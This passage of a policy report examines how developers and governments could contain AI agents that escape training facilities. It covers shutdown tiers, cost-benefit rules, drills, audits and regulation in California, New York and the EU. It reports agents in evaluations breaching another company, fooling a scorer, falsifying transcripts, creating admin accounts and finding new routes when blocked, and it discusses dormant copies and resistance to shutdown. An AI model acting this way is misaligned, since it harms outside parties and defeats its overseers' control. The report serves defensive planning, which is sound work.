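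The TechRadar article criticizes the whole plan for being written for developers and leaving out victims. It counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached outside parties, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. The article also notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

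The criticism is slightly overstated, since the agencies do ask developers to warn victims. But these delays show that such a request does little for a victim if the developer has not noticed the incident. Organizations that never chose to work with frontier AI still need their own records and their own way to cut off an unknown agent.

### The gaps that RAND found in 2025

Somani and colleagues at RAND found in July 2025 that developers' safety frameworks lacked thresholds for an emergency response and had no consistent approach to escalation. The key practices only partly make escalation consistent, because each developer still sets its own severity scores. An official who received a "severe" report from one company and a "moderate" one from another at the same time would not know which to deal with first.

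In their RAND proposals, Somani and colleagues also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up channels through which developers' employees can disclose problems, with protection for whistleblowers. Ordinary reporting depends on a company's leaders knowing about a problem and wanting to disclose it. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board was slow to reach the leaders of incident response. An outside channel might have helped if someone who saw the board had recognized the danger.

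Somani and colleagues also recommend that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures and practice using them. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, a caution supported by the Hugging Face attack a year later. They want more research on containment.

Their most serious warning is that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Models with public weights create a related problem because anyone can run or modify them with little oversight. In either case, shutting down the developer's cluster may achieve nothing, and the response has to take place elsewhere.

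### Accidents and adversaries

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, proposed a framework for loss of control that separates accidental cases from adversarial ones. In an accidental case, people lose control because of how AI systems interact or because people depend on the systems too much. For example, trading agents might react to each other faster than people can follow. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against human control and adapts to the response.

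He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases and authorized, step-by-step escalation for adversarial ones. The response also depends on how far the system has spread into infrastructure, as the table shows.

| Type of case | Little spread into infrastructure | Deep spread into infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, slow | A partial failure of oversight that people can easily correct | Years of growing dependence, until people have lost the skills or institutions to take back control |
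| Accidental, fast | A chain reaction between AI systems, like a sudden market crash | Systems that reinforce each other's actions across several kinds of infrastructure |
| Adversarial, less capable | A system that resists shutdown but cannot do much | Many modest agents that copy themselves across cloud services and personal devices |
| Adversarial, highly capable | A system that has just escaped and has no backup copies yet | A system that resists control and may hold money or physical assets |

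Circuit breakers have a track record in other fields. US stock exchanges halted trading automatically four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Automatic shutdowns are routine at nuclear reactors. But a badly set breaker can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading when an index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. Investors hurried to sell before the halt, the rule closed the market twice in four days, and regulators suspended it. An AI agent that knew about a breaker might likewise hurry to finish before the breaker tripped.

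The Hugging Face attack does not fit neatly into either type. The agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer rather than escape human control, but when OpenAI closed one route, agents found another within days. If a system finds a new route after responders block the old one, a quick restart is dangerous whatever the system was trying to achieve. Gruetzemacher concedes that his framework does not explain how responders would tell the two types apart. Checking whether a system finds new routes when blocked could be a start.

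### Three classes of response

The framework also has three classes of response, which depend on how much infrastructure officials would have to restrict.

| Class | Limit of the response | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than one data center | Automatic stop, sandboxing, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
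| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Regulators order systems off, divide national networks and control access to computing | Officials cut networks, deny the system computing power and coordinate with other countries |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure over a wide area | Several countries shut down systems together and separate their infrastructure | Officials shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

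OpenAI's shutdowns in July belong in Class 0. Gruetzemacher gives a similar hypothetical example in which an agent spreads malware that exploits unknown flaws. The developer notices, stops it, and runs later tests under tighter security. A Class 0 response can therefore follow an incident that does considerable damage.

He expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1. Once an incident needs measures beyond a single data center, it probably involves coordinated agents or scattered copies, so closing two or three data centers is unlikely to be enough. Planners should not count on an intermediate stage in which to find out who has authority over networks and cloud providers. The developer lacks that authority and may never have spoken to the people who have it.

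Class 2 requires very high confidence that the threat is real and a decision at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher admits that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly. He considers circuit breakers mostly unsuitable here because a false alarm would be so destructive, but he does not rule out one with an extreme threshold in case people have lost the ability to act. This exception deserves more skepticism than he gives it, because an automatic device that can shut down a country's power would be an attractive target for a hostile government, and perhaps for the AI system as well.

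No country could carry out the upper classes of response alone if copies of the AI were running abroad. Gruetzemacher lists a plan for international coordination among his main omissions. Without one, a government would have to persuade other governments to cooperate during the emergency or violate their sovereignty.

### Options for the whole world

Gruetzemacher also draws on a 2025 RAND analysis by Vermeer of technical options for stopping a rogue AI system that has spread around the world. The options include shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialized AI tools. These tools could hunt for the rogue system, or they could be "digital vermin" that multiply quickly and use up the computing resources it needs. Nobody has tried any of these options against an AI system, so the harms in the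 table are inferred from how each one would work.

| Option | Main obstacle | Harm it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide internet shutdown | A complete shutdown is very difficult, and copies could survive a partial one | Payments, supply chains and medical services would fail, and responders would lose communications too |
| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Damage would be uneven, and shielded computers could survive | Power failures, damaged satellites and a risk that another country mistakes it for an attack |
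| AI hunter | It would probably need as much freedom as the system it hunts | People might lose control of a second system, which could also damage ordinary computers |
| Digital vermin | Vermeer is unsure that they could compete with a rogue AI | They would slow or crash the computers that people depend on |

Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown gives a rough idea of some of these harms. The government cut off nearly all access for five days, and the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. That shutdown affected one country, whose government could order a few large providers to disconnect. The global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately controlled networks, and far more depends on it now than in 2011.

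In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 km away, and the radiation damaged several satellites. Most of Hawaii's electrical equipment kept working, but it was much less delicate than modern electronics. The test shows that a pulse can cause damage far away, but it is poor evidence that one would disable a particular set of computers.

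The AI hunter also has a discouraging precedent. In 2003, someone released Welchia, a self-spreading program that removed another, called Blaster, and installed the missing security update. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to protect. A modern hunter could be far more selective, but its target might hide or fight back.

Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful after containment than during it, because they don't quickly cut off the power and networks the rogue system depends on. This seems right. A tool that hunts slowly on disconnected machines would also be easier for people to supervise.

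### When a shutdown costs more than it saves

An emergency response can do more damage than the incident that prompted it. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although the attackers had not taken control of it. Deliveries stopped for about five days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel.

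Officials can compare the costs with a simple rule. A shutdown is worth ordering if

*p × e × H > C*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm still to come if nobody acts, *e* is the share of that harm that the shutdown would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that the harm would be $1 trillion, a shutdown would prevent half of it, and the cost is $50 billion. Leaders should then act if they think the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being real. (These numbers are also invented.)

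If copies of the system are already running elsewhere, the same shutdown might prevent only 5 percent of the harm. Even if leaders were certain that the alarm was real, the harm prevented would then only just offset the losses caused by the shutdown. A late shutdown can therefore be a bad choice even in a real emergency, which is a strong argument for acting early and on a small scale.

False alarms are the main problem with rare emergencies. If a real Class 2 emergency happens once in 500 years, and the warning system also gives a false alarm once in 50 years, ten out of eleven alarms are false. Better evidence at the time of an alarm could raise the probability that it is real well above one in eleven, but an AI system could spread further while that evidence is collected.

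Gruetzemacher suggests that each class of response should become available when damage to society reaches roughly the amount that the response itself would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but the comparison should use expected future harm, because no shutdown can undo damage that has already happened. A government that waited for $50 billion of losses might act too late to get most of the benefit.

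If *H* has no limit, the rule justifies a Class 2 shutdown after every alarm, however weak, and no longer helps anyone choose. This is a problem for the argument that human extinction makes *H* so large that even a very small chance justifies a shutdown. Shutting down power over a wide area could itself kill very large numbers of people. Gruetzemacher expects such measures to affect billions through lost medical care, food and water, and reserves them for the imminent loss of human control. The argument for ever using them therefore depends on good evidence that the threat is real and that the shutdown would work.

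### Copies that survive the shutdown

Containment stops a system from acting freely but may not remove it. Gruetzemacher calls the removal "threat neutralization" and insists that it must come before officials lift their restrictions. Otherwise, they would face the same threat again after going through the disruption of a shutdown. In an accident, it might be enough to disable the mechanism that agents were using to coordinate, but an adversarial system could leave dormant copies or try to persuade people that it was gone.

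His proposals include restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. Officials could also keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, or replace the networks and computers. Replacement would give them almost complete confidence, but he doubts that any society would discard working equipment to guard against something nobody could find, unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

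The dormant-copy scenario requires an AI system to gain access to many devices and predict how people will respond. No known incident has come close to it. The leftover keys that agents used in July were a milder version of the problem, so planners have good reason to check for leftovers even if they find the larger scenario far-fetched.

### The case for resilience

If shutdowns are dangerous mainly because people depend on the systems that would go down, preparation can make shutdowns less dangerous. In the example above, halving the cost of a shutdown to $25 billion would lower the probability needed for action from 10 percent to 5 percent. Leaders could act earlier, when they have less evidence but the shutdown would do more good. They would also act on more false alarms, though each would cost less.

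CISA's CI Fortify program helps essential services prepare to run in isolation. A water company cut off from outside networks, for example, would need local controls, staff who can operate pumps by hand, and enough treatment chemicals to last until deliveries resume. These preparations help whether a hostile government attacks the network or the company's own government shuts the network down to stop an AI system.

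Some evidence suggests that isolated operation can work. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three power companies. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, because the equipment still had manual controls and people knew how to use them. Operating in isolation for months would be much harder, since fuel, spare parts and wages all depend on networks outside the company.

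CISA also published a wider strategy, CISA 2030, in October 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) reports that the strategy includes emergency satellite communications and updated exercises for keeping essential functions running. Communications are especially important because officials who shut down a network still have to tell each other when to turn it back on. There are no results yet, and CISA has 180 days to produce an implementation plan with measures of success.

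Gruetzemacher puts food and power among the priorities. He reports that researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe but no state has acted on their findings. That inaction casts some doubt on his claim that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. Few people oppose food reserves in principle, but governments have to pay for them every year without knowing whether anyone will need them.

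He distinguishes these preparations from measures that keep human control possible. Autonomous robots could have hardware that requires regular authorization from equipment people control. Power plants could keep physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and require more than one person for a restart. He builds on RAND work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who argue that good security engineering can close the reliable routes and leave a superintelligent system with uncertain ones, such as persuading a person. Persuasion can fail, as it did when an open-source maintainer refused code that agents in AISI's July tests were pressing him to accept. But one refusal is weak evidence that this defense would work against systems far more capable than today's.

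Gruetzemacher also suggests that resilience could deter a rogue AI system, because a credible threat of shutdown makes a takeover harder to plan. This is the most speculative part of his case. It assumes a system that knows about the preparations, weighs its chances and would rather wait than take the risk. He recognizes elsewhere that a system expecting replacement by a newer model might attempt a takeover anyway.

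### Which measures have evidence behind them

The support for these measures is very uneven, and it generally gets weaker as they move away from the training site.

| Measure | Evidence | What remains argument |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the developer's own agents and cancel their access | Developers did both in 2026 | Whether it would work against agents that control the stop system |
| Check isolation before a restart | Agents escaped again within about a day when OpenAI resumed in July | Which checks are sufficient |
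| Recover without training concealment | Laboratory work shows that penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions | Whether any complete recovery procedure prevents this |
| Report near misses | Long use in aviation | Whether AI developers will report candidly without legal protection |
| Run essential services in isolation | Ukraine restored power by hand in 2015 | Whether services could continue for months |
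| National circuit breakers | Long use in stock markets | Whether they would stop AI systems without causing panic or evasion |
| Worldwide internet shutdown or AI hunters | National shutdowns and the Welchia program show some of the harm | Whether either would stop a rogue system |
| Class 2 power shutdown | Blackouts show the harm | Whether enough copies would stop to justify it |

The harm from losing power is the best documented item in the lower half of the table. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had electricity again within two days. Researchers later estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. A Class 2 shutdown could cover a far larger area and last until officials were satisfied that no copy remained. Nobody has shown how officials would confirm that every copy was gone.

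## Exercises and audits of how ready developers are

A developer can have a good emergency plan and still be unable to carry it out. The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. A facilitator describes the situation, then adds new facts and asks what each person would do next as the discussion goes on.

### What a tabletop exercise can test

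A developer could base an exercise on OpenAI's alert of June 27. In the scenario, agents are scanning the research network on a Saturday, and the engineer on duty has to decide whether the evaluation may continue. The facilitator then reveals that the agents have been passing messages to each other, and that nobody at the company that owns the building is answering the phone. An hour or two of this would probably show whether the engineer knows who may end the run, whether anyone thinks to tell the leaders of incident response, and who would warn an outside company. The exercise tests roles, authority and communication, which were all weak points at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

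A tabletop exercise cannot show whether a technical stop works, because the model counts as off as soon as someone says it is. It would not have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency brakes but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Only live tests, such as the stand-down drill, can help answer that question.

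Exercises can also be too easy. The US Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from the 2014 Emergency Management Reviews* (2015) found that exercises at the department's sites did not consistently test the worst consequences in the sites' own bounding analyses. They also did not test how the sites would work with outside organizations. Some had such weak evaluation criteria that nobody examined the whole emergency program critically. The sites had these problems despite decades of practice and a regulator's manual. A developer new to exercises could easily rehearse only the escape of a single agent on a weekday, with no victims outside the company, and conclude that it was ready.

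### Government exercises

CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents on June 13, 2024. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, practicing how to share information and coordinate a response to a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA held another exercise in San Francisco that September, with a scenario set in the financial sector, and used both to write a guide to voluntary information sharing, which it published in January 2025. The exercises treated AI mainly as a cybersecurity problem. They took place two years before AI agents in a developer's own tests attacked another company.

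RAND has since run exercises on what governments would do after an AI disaster. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of them, with 119 participants drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and a global pandemic follows. Running the same scenario ten times lets the organizers see which problems recur regardless of who takes part, which a single large exercise would not. But the scenario begins with people misusing a model, and the emergency is already far beyond any computing cluster. The exercises are therefore much more useful to officials planning a public health response than to engineers who have to stop a training run.

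An exercise can reveal a problem without leading anyone to fix it. In 2019, the US health department led Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. COVID-19 reached the United States about three months later, and much of the same confusion returned. For a developer, the most informative part of an exercise report may be the list of fixes, with a name and a date for each.

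### What the companies are rehearsing

AI companies hold their own exercises, and the ones outsiders know most about are political. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on October 9 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They are trying to identify the worst cases, but their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can shape the laws that would follow.

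OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" for a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither the reported planning nor OpenAI's statement includes a timed shutdown test. The companies may well run such tests without disclosing them, but the reported exercises are evidence of preparation for the public reaction, not for the emergency itself.

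Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to 12 months. But Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called the idea of a swarm of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". He may be right, but developers would still need to rehearse stopping their own agents, because several agents had already attacked outsiders by then.

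### The Guidelight assessment

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, assessed how well prepared Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were to keep control of their own models. Guidelight's founders used to work at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Steven Adler, was a safety researcher there. They know from experience how such a company works, but their past employment is also relevant when comparing OpenAI's scores with its rivals'.

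Guidelight used only public documents and scored each company from 0 to 5 on six practices. According to Assodigitale's *I laboratori AI non spiegano come contenere un modello fuori controllo* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, pausing them when flagged behavior increases, and having independent parties check the controls. No company scored above 3 on any practice.

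One of the six practices is publishing a containment plan, a protocol written in advance for when a developer detects a model trying to get around human control. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Guidelight expects the plan to specify which permissions the developer will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when the developer must take the model completely offline.

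Anthropic and OpenAI tied in the overall grades, but OpenAI came first on the containment plan, with a 3, and Anthropic and Meta came last. The two results are easy to confuse because news summaries led with the containment ranking.

OpenAI earned its 3 mostly because it had paused or ended workloads, including internal training, several times after safety incidents and had described the steps required before a restart. Guidelight still found no formal public plan for the next incident. Adler linked the better score to the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI disclosed more about how it isolates a misbehaving model. This way of scoring is somewhat odd, since a developer whose agents had never escaped would have had no shutdowns to describe, though it could have published a plan.

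In reply, OpenAI said it has a process for restricting permissions, pausing workloads, limiting distribution or taking a model offline, and that it has used this process. Google said the assessment did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risks.

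The assessment predates OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and the practices the US agencies issued in October, so some of the scores may already be out of date.

### A high safety grade is not readiness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies on a much wider range of safety work. Its rankings of the same companies, which Axios summarized in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), are quite different.

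| Company | Guidelight's containment-plan score, August 2026 | Future of Life Institute's overall result, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Highest (3 out of 5) | C |
| Google | Between highest and lowest | C (for Google DeepMind) |
| xAI | Between highest and lowest | Failing grade, seventh place |
| Anthropic | Joint lowest | C+, first place |
| Meta | Joint lowest | Fourth place |

Anthropic came first in one assessment and joint last in the other. The two results can be consistent, because a company can do good research and careful testing while publishing almost nothing about what happens when its safeguards fail. An official would learn little from the overall grade about which developer could stop a model at night.

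The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a section closer to the subject, on "existential safety". It was the industry's weakest section, and no company scored above a C-. Reviewers credited some constructive attempts, including Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions for loss of control, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on reading models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention", and OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert supports this point.

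### Promises to pause

According to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an earlier comparison of twelve companies' published policies, found that they commonly included conditions for halting development.

Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries, and total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Among other gaps, almost none of the frameworks stated a capability level at which the company would pause development. This is compatible with METR's comparison, because a company can promise to halt if its safeguards are inadequate without saying which test result would show that they are. People who want to continue can then always argue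 that the condition has not been met.

Since July, OpenAI has paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, shortly after reviewers marked it down for weakening its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to actual safety, although it had in mind companies that do less than they say. But OpenAI paused only after the Hugging Face attack, and a written threshold would have been most useful on June 27.

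### Who may order a stop

*All the labs AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the bodies that dealt with serious risks under the companies' published policies before the 2026 revisions. At Anthropic, high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the board's members. At Google DeepMind, internal councils would review and approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

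These arrangements suit a dangerous test result like Astra's, when leaders have some days to decide, but not an emergency at 5 a.m. on a Sunday with agents already loose on the network. Carlucci and colleagues found no published document that gave anyone the job of pausing an agent, though OpenAI has since authorized the staff who receive its most severe alerts to do so.

The companies had also published little about how they would control models used internally. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025) recorded "No public control plan found" for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had promised that, once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers, it would make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. OpenAI had promised to require stronger safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use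 once a model reached its "High" level for cybersecurity. A rule about internal use might not have covered agents still in training, like those that reached the internet in May 2026.

### Why a plan may exist without being public

None of these studies shows that a company has no plan. Assodigitale says this about the Guidelight assessment, which measured what outsiders can verify. A developer could score zero even with a well-rehearsed protocol if it kept that protocol private.

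Developers have legitimate reasons to keep their emergency plans private. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, cites competition and legal exposure. A company that publishes very specific commitments and then fails to keep them could be sued for deceptive advertising. Publishing a detailed plan would also help an intruder or a future model get around it.

These reasons justify withholding the details of a plan, but they don't explain why a company would refuse to say whether one exists. US nuclear operators publish much of their emergency plans and keep their security plans secret, and a developer could divide its information in a similar way. It could publish the job titles of the people who may stop a training run, the time limits they work to, and the date of the last full drill, while withholding its network routes and the locations of its monitors. A company that had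 tested its plan would seem to benefit from saying so. Silence is therefore some evidence that the plan is weak or missing, though not strong evidence when lawyers are advising everyone to say less.

A published plan would not prove much on its own either, because staff may decide not to use it.

### What an auditor would need to see

SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* points out that it is possible to check whether a company has planned for containment, even though nobody can test a forecast of human extinction in the near term. The check requires access that outsiders seldom get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, and finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies fall short of what is normal in older industries.

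The US Department of Energy's *Emergency Management Program Review* (2019) shows roughly what a fuller inspection covers. Its 15 headings include drills, notifications, coordination with offsite responders, recovery, and the program's checks of its own readiness. An auditor of an AI training facility would probably learn the most from four kinds of record.

Drill records should include the failures and what the company did about them. A file that contains only successes suggests that the drills were easy. The auditor should also check when the drills took place, because a 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, and all three of OpenAI's alerts came at weekends. Unannounced drills at an hour chosen by the auditor would be better still.

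Stop times need a consistent definition. Suppose an alarm sounds, an engineer gives the order to stop 25 minutes later, and the last agent stops 45 minutes after that. The company could report a stop time of 45 minutes, but the agents had 70 minutes to act. The auditor should ask for the interval from the alarm to the last recorded action and pay more attention to the slowest case than to the average.

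Access lists show who can start a run, stop it, restart it or change the logs. The auditor should extract the list from the system and compare it with the company's records. A list that managers wrote from memory would have missed the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in July. The comparison would also reveal former employees who can still start a run and night staff who lack permission to stop one.

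Decisions made during real events are the best evidence, because the people who made them knew they would lose something by stopping. The auditor needs the notes staff wrote at the time, and needs to choose cases from the complete log of alerts, including those nobody acted on. If the company chooses the cases, the auditor will mostly see alerts the company handled well.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between what AI can do and what people can control widening dangerously fast. Such accounts don't measure readiness, and contented employees rarely contact reporters, but worried employees may still know which alarms everyone ignores. Their fears also make the internal plan more important, because a model too dangerous to release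 stays in the facility, where the developer's own containment is the main protection.

Making an auditor independent is harder than drawing up a list of documents. The Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* argues that private auditors face conflicts of interest and can see only what the company allows. It notes that the outside investigators of the July attack struggled to get the full dataset and could not question the model. It calls for continuous access that a company cannot withdraw.

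How long an audit stays valid depends on how quickly the facility changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. An audit at the lowest level could confirm that a stop command worked on the day of the visit. A new model, a new tool or a different night shift could make that result out of date within weeks.

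## How training facilities are regulated

A developer can ignore an auditor's findings unless a law or contract makes them binding. Many laws already apply to a frontier training facility, but most don't address the escape of a model.

### Building, company, model or event

The oldest rules for training facilities apply to the building. A data center needs zoning approval, a grid connection and fire inspections, and its generators usually need an air-pollution permit. In July 2025, for example, the county health department in Memphis gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1. The department had to consider the turbines' emissions but did not have to consider risks from the AI models.

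This kind of law is getting stricter. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and that the Senate has advanced a bill to protect other customers from the cost of powering them. A town that can refuse a building permit arguably has more power over a training facility than any AI regulator. But it would normally have to refuse on grounds such as noise, water use or electricity demand, and a poorly contained facility is not necessarily worse on these than a well-contained one.

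Lawmakers have tied newer rules to a company's revenue, the computing used in training, or the harm an incident causes. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses all three. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, and only they are subject to the law's civil penalties. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no product could therefore train a frontier model with few duties under this law.

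### No license to train

No jurisdiction appears to require a license for a training facility or training run based on what the model might do. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closest to a permit requirement in US law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if it is closely held, its owners. The filing is a form of registration because the developer does not have to show that a training run would be safe.

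The EU requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's computing threshold. The company may learn this before training ends. China reviews some AI services before their public release. Neither the EU nor China requires companies to get government approval for training.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to fully shut down a model before they started training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill, and that a working group convened after the veto laid the basis for SB 53. The later law dropped the requirement for a shutdown capability before training.

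### California, New York and the European Union compared

New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure from California's 15 days. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

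The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the code or in some other way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with the two state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
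|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Unreleased models | Covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights | Covers models under development in New York; reports must mention internal use | The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market; the code covers the whole life of a model |
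| Required plan | Published framework, including how the company responds to critical incidents | Similar framework | Safety and security framework under the code |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; longer for other harms |
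| Outside checks | The framework must describe the use of third parties | Similar | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | State attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

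The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office in New York will administer the act but enforce only certain provisions. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI.

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Its SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but a company that used none could in principle comply by saying so.

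California's maximum penalty is about $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in just over $500 million a year. The EU could fine the same company €15 million or more. California's penalty may still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, but it is probably much smaller than the cost of pausing a large training run for a day.

### Would the July attack have counted?

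SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The remaining type is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out.

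Under these definitions, an agent could copy its weights to a server abroad without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the developer. This is a serious gap for emergency planners, because a report would be most useful before the copy does any harm.

The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries or damage on that scale, so only the deception clause could plausibly cover it. The agents tried to fool the evaluation's automated scorer and falsified parts of some transcripts, and the evaluation tested hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, or that the deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. A regulator should be told about an attack on another company without first having to settle these disputes.

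The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. OpenAI traced the attack on July 20, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21. If a law had instead treated the June 27 alert as reportable, because agents were moving through the company's network without permission, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents reached Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, during the attack.

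According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has proposed a change to SB 53 that would narrow the gap by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This standard would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than one based on deaths and billions of dollars in damage. But monitoring alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's monitors raised an alert on June 27 and staff let the run continue.

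SB 53 also gives employees a way to raise problems that their managers have missed or played down. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a training team who noticed agents passing notes might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a legal violation.

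### The kill-switch bill and the White House accord

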